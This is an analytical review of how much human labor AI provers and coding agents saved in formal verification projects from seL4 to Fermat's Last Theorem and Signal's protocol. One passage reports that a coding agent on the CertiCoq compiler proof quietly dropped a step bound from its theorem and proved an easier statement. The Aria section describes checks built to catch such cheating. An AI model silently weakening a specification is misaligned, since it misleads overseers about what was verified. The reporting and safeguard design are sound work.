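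Even so, the best combination of model and agent completed more than 80 percent of the system tasks. It also proved 33 lemmas that the developers of Atmosphere, a verified operating system, had not yet finished. These proofs are better evidence of saved labor than re-proving finished lemmas, because there was no human proof to reproduce. People had still written the lemma statements and the surrounding system.

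Newer benchmarks are meant to use more realistic programs. P³ adds one based on GitHub libraries. *AutoSpec* (2026) translates existing Rust programs into Lean with a conventional tool rather than a language model, which might change what the programs do.

### Why the success rate overstates the saving

The OSDI system proved 77.6 percent of the theorems, but those theorems account for only 36.2 percent of the lines in the human proofs. The human proofs averaged about 3 lines for the theorems it proved and about 16 for the ones it didn't, and its success rate on proofs longer than ten lines was only around 20 percent. Labor on seL4 grew roughly in proportion to lines of proof, so the system would have saved about 4 of the 11 person-years spent on the two refinement proofs. Applying the 77.6 percent to all of seL4's 20.5 person-years would put the saving at about 16, but that assumes the share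 of theorems proved equals the share of labor saved. The gain over existing tools is smaller still, because Sledgehammer, which Isabelle users already have, covers 15.0 percent of the lines alone.

Even 4 person-years is probably too high, because people had already found lemmas that were true, useful and provable. A system that re-proves those lemmas doesn't have to discover invariants or revise definitions and specifications. During seL4's first refinement, the team had to discover the invariants and change the specifications about 500 times. Jain and colleagues cite a month-long study of Rocq users in which more than 75 percent of proof attempts required rewriting the initial definitions or specifications.

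The provers can also draw on existing libraries. For a lemma about how seL4 handles memory faults, the human proof is a single command, because engineers had already proved the facts it needs about reading the processor's fault registers. The system by He and colleagues didn't use those facts and wrote a 29-step proof instead. Isabelle accepts both proofs, but someone may have to repair the longer one when the kernel changes.

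Much of the system's skill came from fine-tuning on seL4's proofs too. Without it, the same 7-billion-parameter model proved none of the theorems in the same search. The developers of a new kernel would have no finished proofs of their own to train on, but some of the skill does transfer. The system proved 65.1 percent of the theorems in an Isabelle project about x86 processors without further training.

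He and colleagues also report that their system reduces the effort of writing proofs by 79.8 percent when it works with a human expert. They simulated the expert by giving the system the first lines of each existing human proof and checking whether it could finish. If it needed the first three lines of a ten-line proof, they counted a saving of 70 percent. Theorems the system proved without help counted as a saving of 100 percent and contribute 77.6 of the 79.8 points, so the simulated collaboration adds only 2.2 points. The calculation also gives a one-line proof the same weight as a hundred-line proof. In an earlier version of the paper, they used a different formula and reported 71.1 percent.

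None of these prover studies timed experts with and without the tool. *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (2026) did time people, but they were translating mathematical proofs into Lean. Across 41 trials with seven participants, AI tools had no statistically significant effect on time, and the estimate was too imprecise to rule out either a large saving or a large loss of time. In *Can Large Language Models Help Students Prove Software Correctness?* (2025), 14 master's students each solved two software verification problems in Dafny, one with ChatGPT and one without, but student exercises can't establish how many person-years an expert team would save on a kernel.

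## General coding agents as proof writers, 2025–2026

The provers trained on seL4 and CompCert take one lemma and return a proof. A coding agent can do more of an engineer's job because it reads files, runs tools and revises its work in a loop without step-by-step direction. Companies built such agents for ordinary programming. In 2025 a researcher at Galois, a formal methods company, tried one, Anthropic's Claude Code, on a 2009 paper the researcher had co-written about concurrent programs.

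Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* explains that specialized provers had been of little use in formal verification projects because proving a single theorem is only one part of working in Lean. Someone also has to decide which concepts a theory needs, express them in Lean, break big theorems into lemmas, and find out why Lean rejects something. One theorem in the project turned out to be false because of the data type chosen earlier. Claude Code fixed this on its second try, under close supervision, by switching to another type and rewriting several definitions and proofs.

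The researcher acted as a project manager, telling the agent to start the next stage of a plan the agent had written. It produced 2,535 lines of Lean, about half of them proof, and got about halfway through the plan. The researcher thought that working by hand would probably have been faster, but nobody timed the work. Each request took five to ten minutes, which was too short for the researcher to do much else. The agent also got the theory wrong a few times, wrote the errors into its comments, and later treated those comments as fact. Lean didn't flag these errors, so only someone who knew the theory could notice them.

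In December 2025, when experts still had to guide the agents, Kleppmann predicted that proof writing would become fully automatic within a few years. He argued that for most systems, bugs cost less than the proofs that would prevent them, partly because users bear much of the cost of bugs. He expected automation to make proofs cheaper than bugs for much more software. The hard part would then be writing the specification, which he considers far quicker than writing a proof. seL4's records appear to support him, although the team did much of its specifying during the proofs.

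Kleppmann did not quantify the fall in price. *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, a page by F*'s developers, dates the turning point to late 2025, when models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 became available inside coding agents. The projects of 2026 give a better idea of how much labor these agents save.

### Aria's loop and its safeguards

In July 2026, Kan and colleagues tested a coding agent on Iris, a Rocq library for proving properties of concurrent programs that share memory. Iris is a form of separation logic, which lets people reason about one region of memory without considering the others. Researchers have used it to verify Rust libraries, storage systems and hypervisors.

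As in earlier tests, their system, Aria, starts with a lemma without its human proof. It prompts Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, to prove the lemma by any method. The agent usually adapts the proofs of similar lemmas nearby. Aria then runs the file through Rocq. If a step fails, the agent receives the line number, the error message and the goal that was open at that point. For example, if the agent is proving that "P and Q" implies "Q and P" and uses the assumption P where it needs Q, the feedback identifies that step and shows that Q still needs a proof. The agent then revises its proof in the same conversation, up to 30 times. Aria also stops any tactic that runs for more than 300 seconds, because some tactics never finish.

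Rocq's checker can't prevent every kind of cheating, because the agent can edit the whole file. If the agent deleted a difficult lemma or replaced it with an easier one, the file would still compile. Rocq also has a command, Admitted, that accepts a statement without proof. Aria therefore blocks any edit that adds this command, a new axiom or a new import, and checks after each turn that every target lemma is still there and unchanged. The agent had no internet access and no version history, so it couldn't look up the deleted proofs.

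Aria proved every lemma in all four of its test sets:

| Library | Lemmas | Proved on first attempt | Most retries for one lemma | Mean model time per lemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, four core modules | 4,257 | 79.2% | 28 | 321 seconds |
| RustBelt, proofs about Rust's standard libraries | 217 | 73% | 13 | 706 seconds |
| reglang, theory of regular languages | 318 | 75.5% | 6 | About half of RustBelt's |
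| iris-lean, three files not yet ported to Lean | 72 | 90.3% | 1 | 97 seconds |

The 4,257 Iris lemmas took 379.7 hours of model time, an average of about 321 seconds each. Times ranged from 9 seconds for the easiest lemma to more than four and a half hours for the hardest.

Earlier provers such as Rango proved barely one lemma in eight on reglang, and they did best on short proofs, which account for little of the labor. Aria proved every lemma, so its success wasn't limited to short proofs.

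Memorization is a more serious concern, because Iris has been public since 2015 and Claude may have seen its proofs in training. Kan and colleagues report that Aria's proofs differ from the originals except where a lemma has an obvious one-line proof. The Lean test is better evidence against memorization, because no Lean proofs of those three files existed, although Rocq proofs of the same mathematics did.

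The Lean files also split that mathematics into 72 lemmas, compared with 49 in the Rocq version. Aria proved 90.3 percent of the Lean lemmas on the first attempt and 75.5 percent of the Rocq lemmas, and Kan and colleagues conclude that smaller lemmas are easier for an agent. The total model time was nearly the same, at about 1.9 hours for Lean and 2.0 for Rocq.

Kan and colleagues also tried open models, which organizations can run on their own computers. Kimi K2.6 proved all 40 lemmas from one Iris file, as Opus 4.7 did, but took about seven times as long. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Kimi with two to three times the tokens. All 40 lemmas have short proofs. Elsewhere in Iris, an open model often failed to prove lemmas that needed more than about 50 lines, even after 30 retries, while Opus wrote correct proofs of more than 200 lines. Most of the labor in seL4 went into the longer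 proofs, so this difference matters more for cost than the tie on the 40 lemmas.

### How much labor the 380 hours replaced

Kan and colleagues write that a single non-trivial Iris lemma can take an expert hours or days, but they didn't time any experts, and many of the 4,257 lemmas are trivial. If a person needed 15 minutes per lemma on average, the whole set would take about 1,060 hours, or 0.6 person-years at 1,800 hours a year. At two hours per lemma, it would take 4.7 person-years. Both averages are plausible, so the speedup can't be calculated from this result.

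The cost in money is also uncertain. Aria ran on a flat-rate subscription, which Kan and colleagues say was much cheaper than paying by the token, but they don't report what the work would have cost at metered prices. The 380 hours cover only the model's reasoning and writing, not the researchers' work on the checks and the driver program.

Aria, like the earlier provers, chose none of the definitions or lemmas, which Iris's developers had refined for more than a decade. Kan and colleagues suggest generating specifications as a next step.

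Some of the proofs also needed tidying. In one case, a human expert had closed all the routine subgoals with a single command, while the agent dealt with them one at a time in a fixed order, so a later change could easily break its proof. Aria hands each accepted proof to a second agent, which shortens it and puts it in the library's style, and Rocq then rechecks it. The rewritten proof in this case was about as short as the expert's.

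### Proofs that nobody had written before

A proof that did not already exist is a fairer test of saved labor. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes one for CertiCoq, a compiler for programs written in Rocq's own language. The proof covers a pass that names every intermediate result, so f(g(x)) becomes "let y be g(x), then compute f(y)". Human experts had taken several months to verify a similar pass, and one of those experts had tried to verify this pass and given up.

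Claude Code, with Claude Opus 4.6, first tried to finish that abandoned attempt, got stuck, and started again using the finished proof of the similar pass as a template. After five days, 62.6 hours of agent activity and 114 human prompts, it had a proof of 7,783 lines, compared with 5,294 for the human one. The agent sometimes worked for hours unattended. The only Rocq a person wrote was a fix to two commands near the end of one file. Paraskevopoulou used a subscription and didn't log the human hours, which were spread between other tasks.

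The human experts' months and the agent's five days aren't directly comparable, because the two proofs aren't equivalent. The experts had to invent the technique that the agent adapted. Their theorem also covers programs that run forever, while the agent's covers only programs that finish. The usual argument for programs that run forever requires the compiled program to take at least as many steps as the source, but here it can take fewer. For example, applying one variable to another takes three steps in the source language and two after compilation.

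When the agent ran into this obstacle, it quietly removed the bound on the number of steps from the theorem and proved the easier statement. Paraskevopoulou discovered the change only while working on the top-level theorem. Aria's safeguard would have caught it, but it needs a correct statement to compare against, and in a new project the statements are still changing. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, about a company's work on cryptographic protocols, describes a softer approach that works only if the agents obey: a written instruction never to change definitions or theorem statements without permission.

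Ioannidis, Swamy and colleagues at Microsoft (*Proofs Promptly*, 2026) used agents to build verified data structures, translate unverified code into a formal language while inferring its specification, and move existing proofs to new frameworks. Experts described problems in plain language, reviewed the agents' specifications, and occasionally supplied an important invariant. The team reports that three experts finished in two weeks what would have taken roughly half a year by hand.

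Three people working for two weeks spend at most six person-weeks. If "half a year" means 26 person-weeks, the speedup is a little over fourfold. If it means half a year for all three experts, the speedup is 13-fold. Either figure would be higher if the experts spent part of the two weeks on other work. The same researchers estimated the manual effort, and they call their account anecdotal, but they are experts in this kind of proof and at least compare human time with human time.

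One of them, Swamy, describes a follow-up project in *Formalizing Data Structures and Algorithms with Agents* (2026). Swamy asked agents to choose algorithms from a standard textbook and prove them correct in F* and Pulse, its extension for programs that change memory. In about a month, the agents produced more than 100,000 lines covering 52 algorithms and data structures, and Swamy wrote none of those lines. The collection includes a doubly linked list, which had once taken a member of the Everest team more than six months. Pulse's logic is well suited to pointers, which may explain part of the speedup.

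The first 10,000 lines came very quickly. Swamy then spent the rest of the month nudging the agents, between other tasks, to improve what they had proved. At first, for example, their proofs allowed a program to loop forever, because Pulse had no way to prove that a loop ends. A colleague added this feature, and the agents used it for nearly every loop in the collection. By the end, people still had around 5,000 lines of specification to review. A month of calendar time is therefore a poor measure of the labor, because Swamy may have spent much less than a month of working time on the project, and the collection will need many more hours of review.

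The lean-zip library has a shorter main theorem. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, reports that in February 2026 a general-purpose AI translated zlib, a widely used compression library written in C, into Lean. The translation passed the test suite, and the AI then proved it correct. In a talk in May, de Moura, the chief architect of Lean, showed this theorem:

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data, for every compression level and all data smaller than 1 GiB

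This rules out any loss of data, which is what users of a compression library care about most. It would also hold for a program that left the data uncompressed, so it doesn't guarantee small files or compatibility with other zlib programs, though the tests provide evidence about compatibility. lean-zip is evidence of what agents can do, but without figures for human hours or model use, we can't tell how much labor or computation it took.

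### The arithmetic behind lf-lean's 350-fold speedup

Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* (February 2026) contains the largest speedup claimed for any of these projects. The company had AI agents translate *Logical Foundations*, a textbook written in Rocq, into Lean and prove that each of its 1,276 statements kept its meaning. A program called rocq-dove generates the specification for each statement from the original text, so people didn't have to write them, and it could do the same for any other Rocq code.

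After an agent translates a statement from Rocq into Lean, an existing tool converts the result back to Rocq, and the agent has to prove that this version is equivalent to the original. Theorem Labs required the parts of the two statements to correspond as well as the whole. Under a looser definition of equivalence, 1 = 1 would be a valid translation of 2 = 2, because Rocq can prove both.

The agents never succeeded when they had to translate more than nine connected statements at once, so the company gave them the finished translations of everything a statement depended on. The agents then completed 1,237 statements without help. Of the other 39, six were very hard and 33 depended on those six. People solved the six in about 15 hours, and the agents did the 33.

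Theorem Labs based its comparison with human labor on the median from a survey of earlier verification projects, 2,558 lines of verified code per person-year. It reports that the proofs in lf-lean would have taken 2.5 person-years by hand. At 2,080 working hours a year, that is 5,200 hours, and dividing by 15 gives about 350. The company says it applied the median to the 215,000 lines of proof, but that would give 84 person-years. The published 2.5 fits only if the median is applied to the 6,000 lines of the original textbook statements. That is reasonable, since the survey counted lines of program, not lines of proof. The table shows how much the estimate depends on this choice.

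| What the estimate counts | Lines | Rate per person-year | Person-years by hand | Speedup over 15 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Rocq statements | 6,000 | 2,558 lines of verified code | 2.3 | About 325 |
| Lean translation | 25,000 | 2,558 lines of verified code | 9.8 | About 1,400 |
| Proofs, at seL4's rate | 215,000 | About 10,000 lines of proof | 22 | About 3,000 |
| Proofs, at the rate for code | 215,000 | 2,558 lines of verified code | 84 | About 11,700 |

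The lower rows are probably overestimates, because agents tend to write longer proofs than people do. Even the top row is a rough guess, because textbook statements are very different from a kernel or a compiler.

The 15-hour figure is a bigger problem because it covers only the six statements that people solved by hand. It leaves out the work on rocq-dove, the grader and the software that ran the agents. Several of the eleven credited contributors worked on these tools. If that work took one person-year, the speedup for this book would fall from 350 times to about 2.5 times. A second translation could reuse the tools, so the 350 figure is better read as a forecast for later projects than as the saving on the first. The company doesn't report what the models cost to run, but the agents wrote about 8.5 million lines, many times what the finished translation needed.

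Theorem Labs argues that this approach keeps human oversight constant as the amount of code grows. That works for translation, optimization and similar tasks, where the old program serves as the specification for the new one. The approach doesn't help with specifying a program that has no predecessor, and a faithful translation also preserves the original's bugs.

### A theorem with an agreed statement

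Mathematical theorems can test proof labor without anyone having to decide what to prove. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Mathematicians began a joint project in 2024 to write a version that Lean could check, and expected it to take years.

In August 2026, a group of Claude agents finished a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Anthropic reports that the proof has 13 million lines, more than five times the size of Lean's main mathematical library. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* says that people wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem, though they sometimes told the agents which parts to work on first. Lean and two independent checkers accepted the proof.

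Earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped cooperating well. The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform developed partly by members of DAPLab (2026), a laboratory at Columbia University. It stores the theorems in a graph of their dependencies, so dozens of agents could see what was left to prove and work in parallel. Before an agent started on a statement, others usually checked whether it was true, which exposed several false ones early. The agents were bad at estimating effort. One morning they planned one to three weeks for the rest of a major step, and they finished it that evening.

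The agents wrote about six billion tokens, roughly 25 times as many as Kaashoek and Zeldovich's agents wrote for xv6. That output would cost $60,000 for every $10 charged per million tokens, and the text that the agents read would cost extra. Anthropic gives neither a price nor the number of hours people worked. Smaller results need much less. In another experiment, agents on three personal subscriptions formalized a well-known theorem about sums of three primes in three days.

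For Fermat's theorem, the agents followed a published exposition of Wiles's proof and adapted 106 files from earlier Lean projects. A team verifying new software has no such proof to follow and may not yet know the right theorem to prove. The seL4 team, for example, changed its specifications many times.

The amount of text that people have to review also differs greatly. To rely on the proof of Fermat's theorem, a person can read one line about whole numbers and ignore the other 13 million lines. For Swamy's 52 textbook algorithms, reviewers have to read about 5,000 lines, slightly more than seL4's entire abstract specification.

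## Proofs about whole compiled programs, October and November 2026

The statement that a program never crashes is weaker than the ones in Swamy's collection, but it leaves people far less to review because it is short and much the same for every program. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, the company behind lf-lean, reported that Claude had proved this statement for parts of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents this as evidence that verifying real-world software no longer takes years of expert effort. In November, Google DeepMind announced proofs of stronger properties for a program built from Signal's messaging code. Both sets of proofs are about compiled programs, the machine code that a processor executes.

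### Why prove machine code

A C programmer writes a[i] to read one element of an array of integers. A compiler turns this into several instructions that multiply i by four, add the result to the array's starting address, and load the value stored there. Machine code has no arrays, only registers and numbered bytes of memory, so a proof has to show that the computed address is inside the array's memory. Nearly every line of C expands like this, so proofs about machine code are long.

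In return, nobody has to trust the compiler. Proofs about machine code can also cover programs written in any language, including hand-written assembly. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, adds that a model of the processor is smaller than a full model of a source language, which further reduces how much has to be trusted.

Another reason is the cost of rewriting existing code. The developers of IronFleet and Hyperkernel wrote their programs to suit the proof, but that isn't an option for a library that thousands of products already use. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) says the main advantage of Anthropic's approach is that nobody has to rewrite existing code in a language made for verification.

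The drawback is that each proof applies to only one binary. A new compiler version may rearrange the instructions even if the source code stays the same, and the proof then needs repair.

### From a fuzz test to a theorem

A fuzz test feeds a program random inputs and checks whether it crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs these tests continuously on more than a thousand open-source projects. A library can't run by itself, so each test needs a harness, a short program that takes a string of bytes and passes it to some of the library's functions. For a library that reads JSON, a common text format for data, the harness might pass the bytes to the parser and then free the memory the parser used.

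Fuzzing can find many bugs but covers very few inputs. There are about 18 billion billion strings of just eight bytes, and a computer testing 10,000 per second would need 58 million years to test them all. Real fuzzers favor inputs that reach new parts of the code, which helps a lot but still leaves almost every input untested.

Anthropic and Theorem kept the harness and replaced the random inputs with a statement about all inputs. If B is the compiled program, including the harness, the theorem has this form:

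for every input x shorter than 64 MB, Run(B, x) exits normally

"Run" means executing the program in a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), a normal exit means no crash, no memory-safety error and no failed assertion. An assertion is a condition that the program checks while it runs.

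The assertions can make the theorem much stronger. A harness for a compression library may compress the input, decompress the result, and fail if the data has changed. Proving that this harness never fails proves that compression loses no data, at least for the inputs and settings the harness uses. *Pre-QED* (2026) says the approach's central premise is that there is no separate specification, because the harness already defines correct behavior.

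The number of inputs below 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so a proof can't go through them one by one. It uses invariants instead, as in seL4. Suppose a parser has to skip the spaces at the start of its input. The input occupies the addresses from s up to, but not including, e, and p is the address of the next byte. A suitable invariant is

s ≤ p ≤ e

If the code compares p with e before each read and stops when they are equal, every read stays within the input. Moving p forward by one then preserves the invariant. This argument works for inputs of any length.

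If the programmer forgot the comparison, the prover would have to show that p is less than e using only the invariant, and it would fail because p may equal e. From the failed step, the programmer could work out that an input of only spaces triggers the bug. Random inputs might miss such an error for years.

### What Claude proved about 123 libraries

Claude completed proofs for 239 harnesses, or entry points, in the 123 libraries. Rocq accepted about 180 million lines of proof (Smith 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), an average of about 750,000 per entry point. OpenNET gives about 600,000 lines for a binary with 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction, so some of the proofs must be considerably longer than that.

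OpenNET reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs during the work, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. These bugs are good evidence that the theorems have practical value, because continuous fuzzing of the libraries had missed them. But where Claude had to change the code, the theorem holds only for the repaired version. People who use the library are still exposed until its maintainers adopt the fix and users install it.

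Anthropic is publishing the proofs for targets whose code needed no changes, and specifications for targets that Claude could not prove. The figure of 239 entry points therefore includes only successes and can't be read as a success rate.

The project also included seven deliberately planted bugs. A planted bug that can crash the program makes the theorem false, so no valid proof can exist. If Rocq accepted a proof anyway, the theorem would have to be too weak or about the wrong program. This is a useful check on a specification, but seven is a small number. A specification that misses a third of all such bugs would still catch all seven about 6 percent of the time.

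The theorems also depend on the model of the computer, in which each program runs as a single thread with a fixed amount of memory and the binary contains all the library code it needs. *Pre-QED* lists what else has to be right, including the models of RISC-V and Linux, the Rocq checker, and the compiler, operating system and hardware that the checker relies on. The people who wrote the models had to get them right only once for all 239 proofs.

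The proofs cover RISC-V binaries that use musl, a simple C library, but most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors with glibc, the more complex C library standard on most Linux systems. An error in the C source, such as a missing bounds check, would usually cause problems on all three processors, so the proofs are also good evidence about the source code. They are weaker evidence about the C library, the compiler's output, and multithreaded behavior, which differ between the two setups.

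*Pre-QED* questions whether fuzz harnesses suit verification. A harness calls some of a library's functions in one particular way, and an application may call others or use the same ones differently. Most harnesses also check for little besides crashes, so a JSON parser that rejected every input could pass. This matters less for existing libraries than for new ones, because years of use have shown that existing libraries broadly do their job.

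Claude also proved two stronger kinds of result. It proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, the compression format, follows the published standard, and it wrote a new interpreter in Rust for part of the Python language and proved it correct in Verus. Python has no official mathematical definition, so the team checked the specification against the real language by running 1.7 million random programs in both the new interpreter and CPython, the standard one. The results agreed for 99.95 percent of the programs, and OpenNET reports that the other 850 or so were known edge cases.

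### Moving to x86

The security companies Zellic and V12 have begun to reduce the difference between the verified binaries and the ones people use. They started in mid-September 2026 and on October 30 published their first result, a Lean proof about every run of a 64-bit x86 program that includes glibc. Leip believes it is the first published proof of this kind.

The function that compares two pieces of text shows why x86 is harder. In musl on RISC-V, it has 14 instructions, including four jumps. The version glibc selects for Zellic's x86 processor has 316 instructions, including 45 jumps. glibc also runs about ten times as many different instructions as musl before a plain C program reaches its own code.

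The first theorem covers "every run" only under one specific processor model, and it allows the program to crash while glibc is starting up. After startup, the program has to end in a specified way. The team has shown that agents and experts can handle x86 within weeks, but one result isn't enough to estimate how much labor 123 libraries would take on x86.

### The cJSON proof and its two ratios

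cJSON is a small JSON parser written in C. The verified code has 391 lines, and the proof has about 630,000, of which only about a tenth is specific to cJSON. Two proof-to-code ratios follow from these figures:

630,000 / 391 ≈ 1,610 lines of proof per line of C

63,000 / 391 ≈ 160 lines of proof per line of C

*AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), a summary of Kleppmann's argument, gives the usual figure for seL4, 23 lines of proof per line of code. This ratio is not a reliable measure of labor. It would imply that each line of cJSON took 70 times as much work as a line of seL4 by the first calculation, and seven times as much by the second, even though a kernel is far harder to verify than a small parser.

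The first ratio divides by too few lines of code. The 391 lines in the denominator leave out the startup code and the parts of the C library in the compiled program, which the proof must cover too. The proof also contains general facts about the processor that other proofs can use.

The second ratio excludes most of the shared material but still includes lines that no person wrote and hardly anyone will read. If a second agent halved the 63,000 lines, the ratio would fall to 80, but the people involved would have saved no time. Reasoning about machine code also takes more steps than reasoning about C, which lengthens the proof without necessarily giving people more work.

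Langley (2026) argues in *We have proof automation now* that once a statement is correct, it matters only that a proof exists, not what the proof contains. Langley makes exceptions for proof maintenance and for proofs so complicated that the checker needs enormous amounts of memory.

### Tokens, machines and people

The resources that matter for these proofs are model tokens, computer time for checking, and human hours. The number of tokens per proof has been falling because newer models need fewer and agents can reuse proofs of code that several programs share.

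The xv6 project gives a rough idea of how much reuse can save. Its agents wrote about 150 tokens for every line of Rocq in the finished proof. At that rate, writing all of cJSON's proof would take about 95 million tokens, and writing only the part specific to cJSON would take about 9.5 million. At $10 per million tokens, the whole proof would cost about $950 and the cJSON-specific part about $95. The text the agents read would cost extra.

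If all 239 proofs were about as long as cJSON's and had the same nine-tenths of their lines in common, they would contain about 150 million lines in total but only about 16 million different ones. The proofs probably share less, because many of the programs depend on other libraries.

The count of accepted lines also understates how much the agents wrote. Keles (2026) says in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that Claude wrote a billion lines of Rocq for the project. If both figures are right, it wrote more than five lines for every line in the accepted proofs. The rest may include failed attempts, earlier versions, and work on targets it never finished.

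Checking the proofs takes a lot of computer time but very little labor. If Rocq checked a million lines in six hours, a pace based loosely on seL4's proofs in Isabelle, 180 million lines would take about 1,080 hours, or 45 days on one machine. The 239 proofs can be checked in parallel, so 239 machines would finish in less than five hours. The pace is a guess, since Rocq and Isabelle differ, but at roughly that speed, checking wouldn't prevent anyone from using proofs this large.

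Anthropic said the work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes. Anthropic's post names 15 authors. If all 15 worked on it full time for three to six weeks, they spent 45 to 90 person-weeks, or 0.9 to 1.7 person-years. That comes to one or two working days per entry point. The real figure could be lower, because few researchers work on only one project, or higher, if other people helped or the authors built tools beforehand. One author, Nickolai Zeldovich, had already verified xv6 on RISC-V with AI agents, and the estimate doesn't include the time he spent gaining that experience.

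### The price of verifying OpenSSL and the Nix collection

Theorem estimates that a larger job, verifying OpenSSL, would cost about $220,000. OpenSSL is a library that encrypts much of the world's internet traffic. At the seL4 team's 2014 rate of $139,000 per person-year, that sum would pay for about 1.6 person-years. OpenSSL has several hundred thousand lines of C, so the estimate is less than a dollar per line, compared with $362 for seL4. But the seL4 team proved full functional correctness, so the comparison is too favorable to the new method if the estimate covers only a no-crash theorem.

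Theorem's second estimate is for the Nix collection, which contains more than 100,000 software packages. The company forecasts that by the end of 2027, verifying 95 percent of the collection's machine code would cost about $134 million, or about 43 times the cost of the seL4 project.

The forecast assumes a doubling every two months. If what doubles is the amount of machine code that a dollar can verify, the cost after t months is

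C(t) = C(0) / 2^(t/d)

where d is the doubling time in months. From late October 2026 to the end of 2027 is about 14 months, enough for seven doublings. The price would therefore fall by a factor of 128, and the same work at October 2026 prices would cost 128 × $134 million, or about $17 billion. The table keeps that starting price and changes only the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 14 months | Cost at the end of 2027 | When the cost reaches $134 million |
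|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 7 | $134 million | December 2027 |
| 3 months | 4.7 | $675 million | July 2028 |
| 4 months | 3.5 | $1.5 billion | February 2029 |
| 6 months | 2.3 | $3.4 billion | April 2030 |
| 12 months | 1.2 | $7.6 billion | October 2033 |
| No further improvement | 0 | $17 billion | Never |

The total depends far more on the doubling time than on anything else in the forecast. The cost is 11 times as high if the doubling time is four months instead of two, or if progress continues at the two-month pace for seven months and then stops.

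Doubling every two months means a 64-fold improvement in a year. Some of it could come from reusing the shared part of a proof, but that is a one-time saving. For cJSON, going from 630,000 new lines to 63,000 is a tenfold saving, equal to 3.3 of the seven doublings. The other 3.7 would have to come from better models, cheaper tokens and better tools. If the starting price already includes reuse, all seven have to come from those three sources.

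Human labor may not get cheaper at the same rate. If a person spent one eight-hour day on each of 100,000 packages, setting up the theorem and dealing with bugs, the work would take about 440 person-years. That would cost about $62 million at the seL4 team's rate, almost half of the forecast total of $134 million. At three days per package, labor alone would cost more than that total. Existing harnesses would reduce this work, but most packages in the collection don't have one from OSS-Fuzz.

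### AlphaProof Code and Signal's protocol

A proof that a program never crashes does not show that it keeps secrets, since a messaging app could send every message unencrypted without crashing. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind addressed this kind of failure by using its agents, called AlphaProof Code, to verify the core cryptographic protections in Signal down to the machine instructions.

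Signal's protocol is a set of rules by which two phones agree on keys and encrypt their messages. The phones keep changing the keys and delete the old ones, so a thief who copies today's keys can't read yesterday's messages. A proof about the rules alone assumes that the phones follow them. If a programmer forgot to delete an old key, that proof would still be valid, but the thief could read earlier messages. A proof about the compiled program can rule out this mistake if the theorem covers the secrecy of earlier messages.

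The team proved selected guarantees for a test program that handles one-to-one sessions and messages, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). The program doesn't contain all of libsignal, the library behind the app, so the proof covers only part of Signal. Ferreira's (2026) headline, *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, could lead readers to think the proof covers everything they use.

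Kohli and Chaudhuri put the length of the proof at over three million lines of Lean in their summary, while EconoTimes reports about 6.5 million. The larger figure may include material that the smaller one leaves out, such as general libraries, but nobody has to read most of the proof in either case.

People still have to read the trusted part, which is about 26,000 lines. That is 0.4 percent of 6.5 million lines, or 0.9 percent of three million. The second share is close to the 1 percent given in *AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026), a German news report on the project. The trusted part is more than five times as long as seL4's abstract specification, though it may also include models of the machine, which the seL4 team counted separately. At 100 lines an hour, one person would need 260 hours, or six and a half working weeks, to read it once.

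The whole proof took four weeks, according to Schock. Human experts decided what to prove, agents built on Google's Gemini Carbon model wrote the proofs, and Signal's staff commented on the method. Even a team of 20 working full time for those four weeks would have spent only about 1.5 person-years, not counting any earlier work on the agents.

DeepMind also put two old bugs back into a separate copy of the code, and in both cases the agents proved that the altered version was insecure. This is stronger evidence than a failed attempt to prove it secure, which might only mean that the agents weren't good enough. But two known bugs are a very small sample, and the experts who wrote the theorems could have had such errors in mind.

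### How the new proofs compare with seL4

Keles complains that people mean many different things when they call software formally verified. The label could apply to all three projects in the table.

| | seL4, 2009 | Anthropic and Theorem, 2026 | AlphaProof Code, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property | The kernel does only what its specification allows | No crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion for inputs under 64 MB | Selected security guarantees of Signal's protocol |
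| Program | One kernel of 8,700 lines of C, 7,500 of them covered | 239 entry points in 123 libraries | One test program for one-to-one sessions and messages |
| What the proof is about | C code at first, machine code later | RISC-V machine code | Machine code |
| Where the specification came from | People wrote 4,900 lines | Existing fuzz harnesses | Experts chose what to prove; about 26,000 trusted lines |
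| Lines of proof | 200,000 | About 180 million | More than 3 million or about 6.5 million |
| Who wrote the proof | People | Claude | Agents built on Gemini |
| Human effort | 20.5 person-years | A few weeks; 0.9 to 1.7 person-years if all 15 authors worked full time | Four weeks with an unknown number of people |

Anthropic and Theorem proved a property that takes much less work to prove than the seL4 team's. The seL4 team showed that every system call does what it should, which also rules out crashes. To prove that cJSON doesn't crash, Claude had to find invariants about where pointers point and how long buffers are, but it didn't have to show that cJSON parses JSON correctly. However, the seL4 team had to trust its compiler in 2009, so the new proofs are stronger in that respect.

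The difference in scope also favors the new project. The libraries have far more code in total than seL4, but each entry point has its own theorem, so a hard invariant in one library doesn't make the next one harder to verify. In seL4, proof effort may grow with the square of the system's size.

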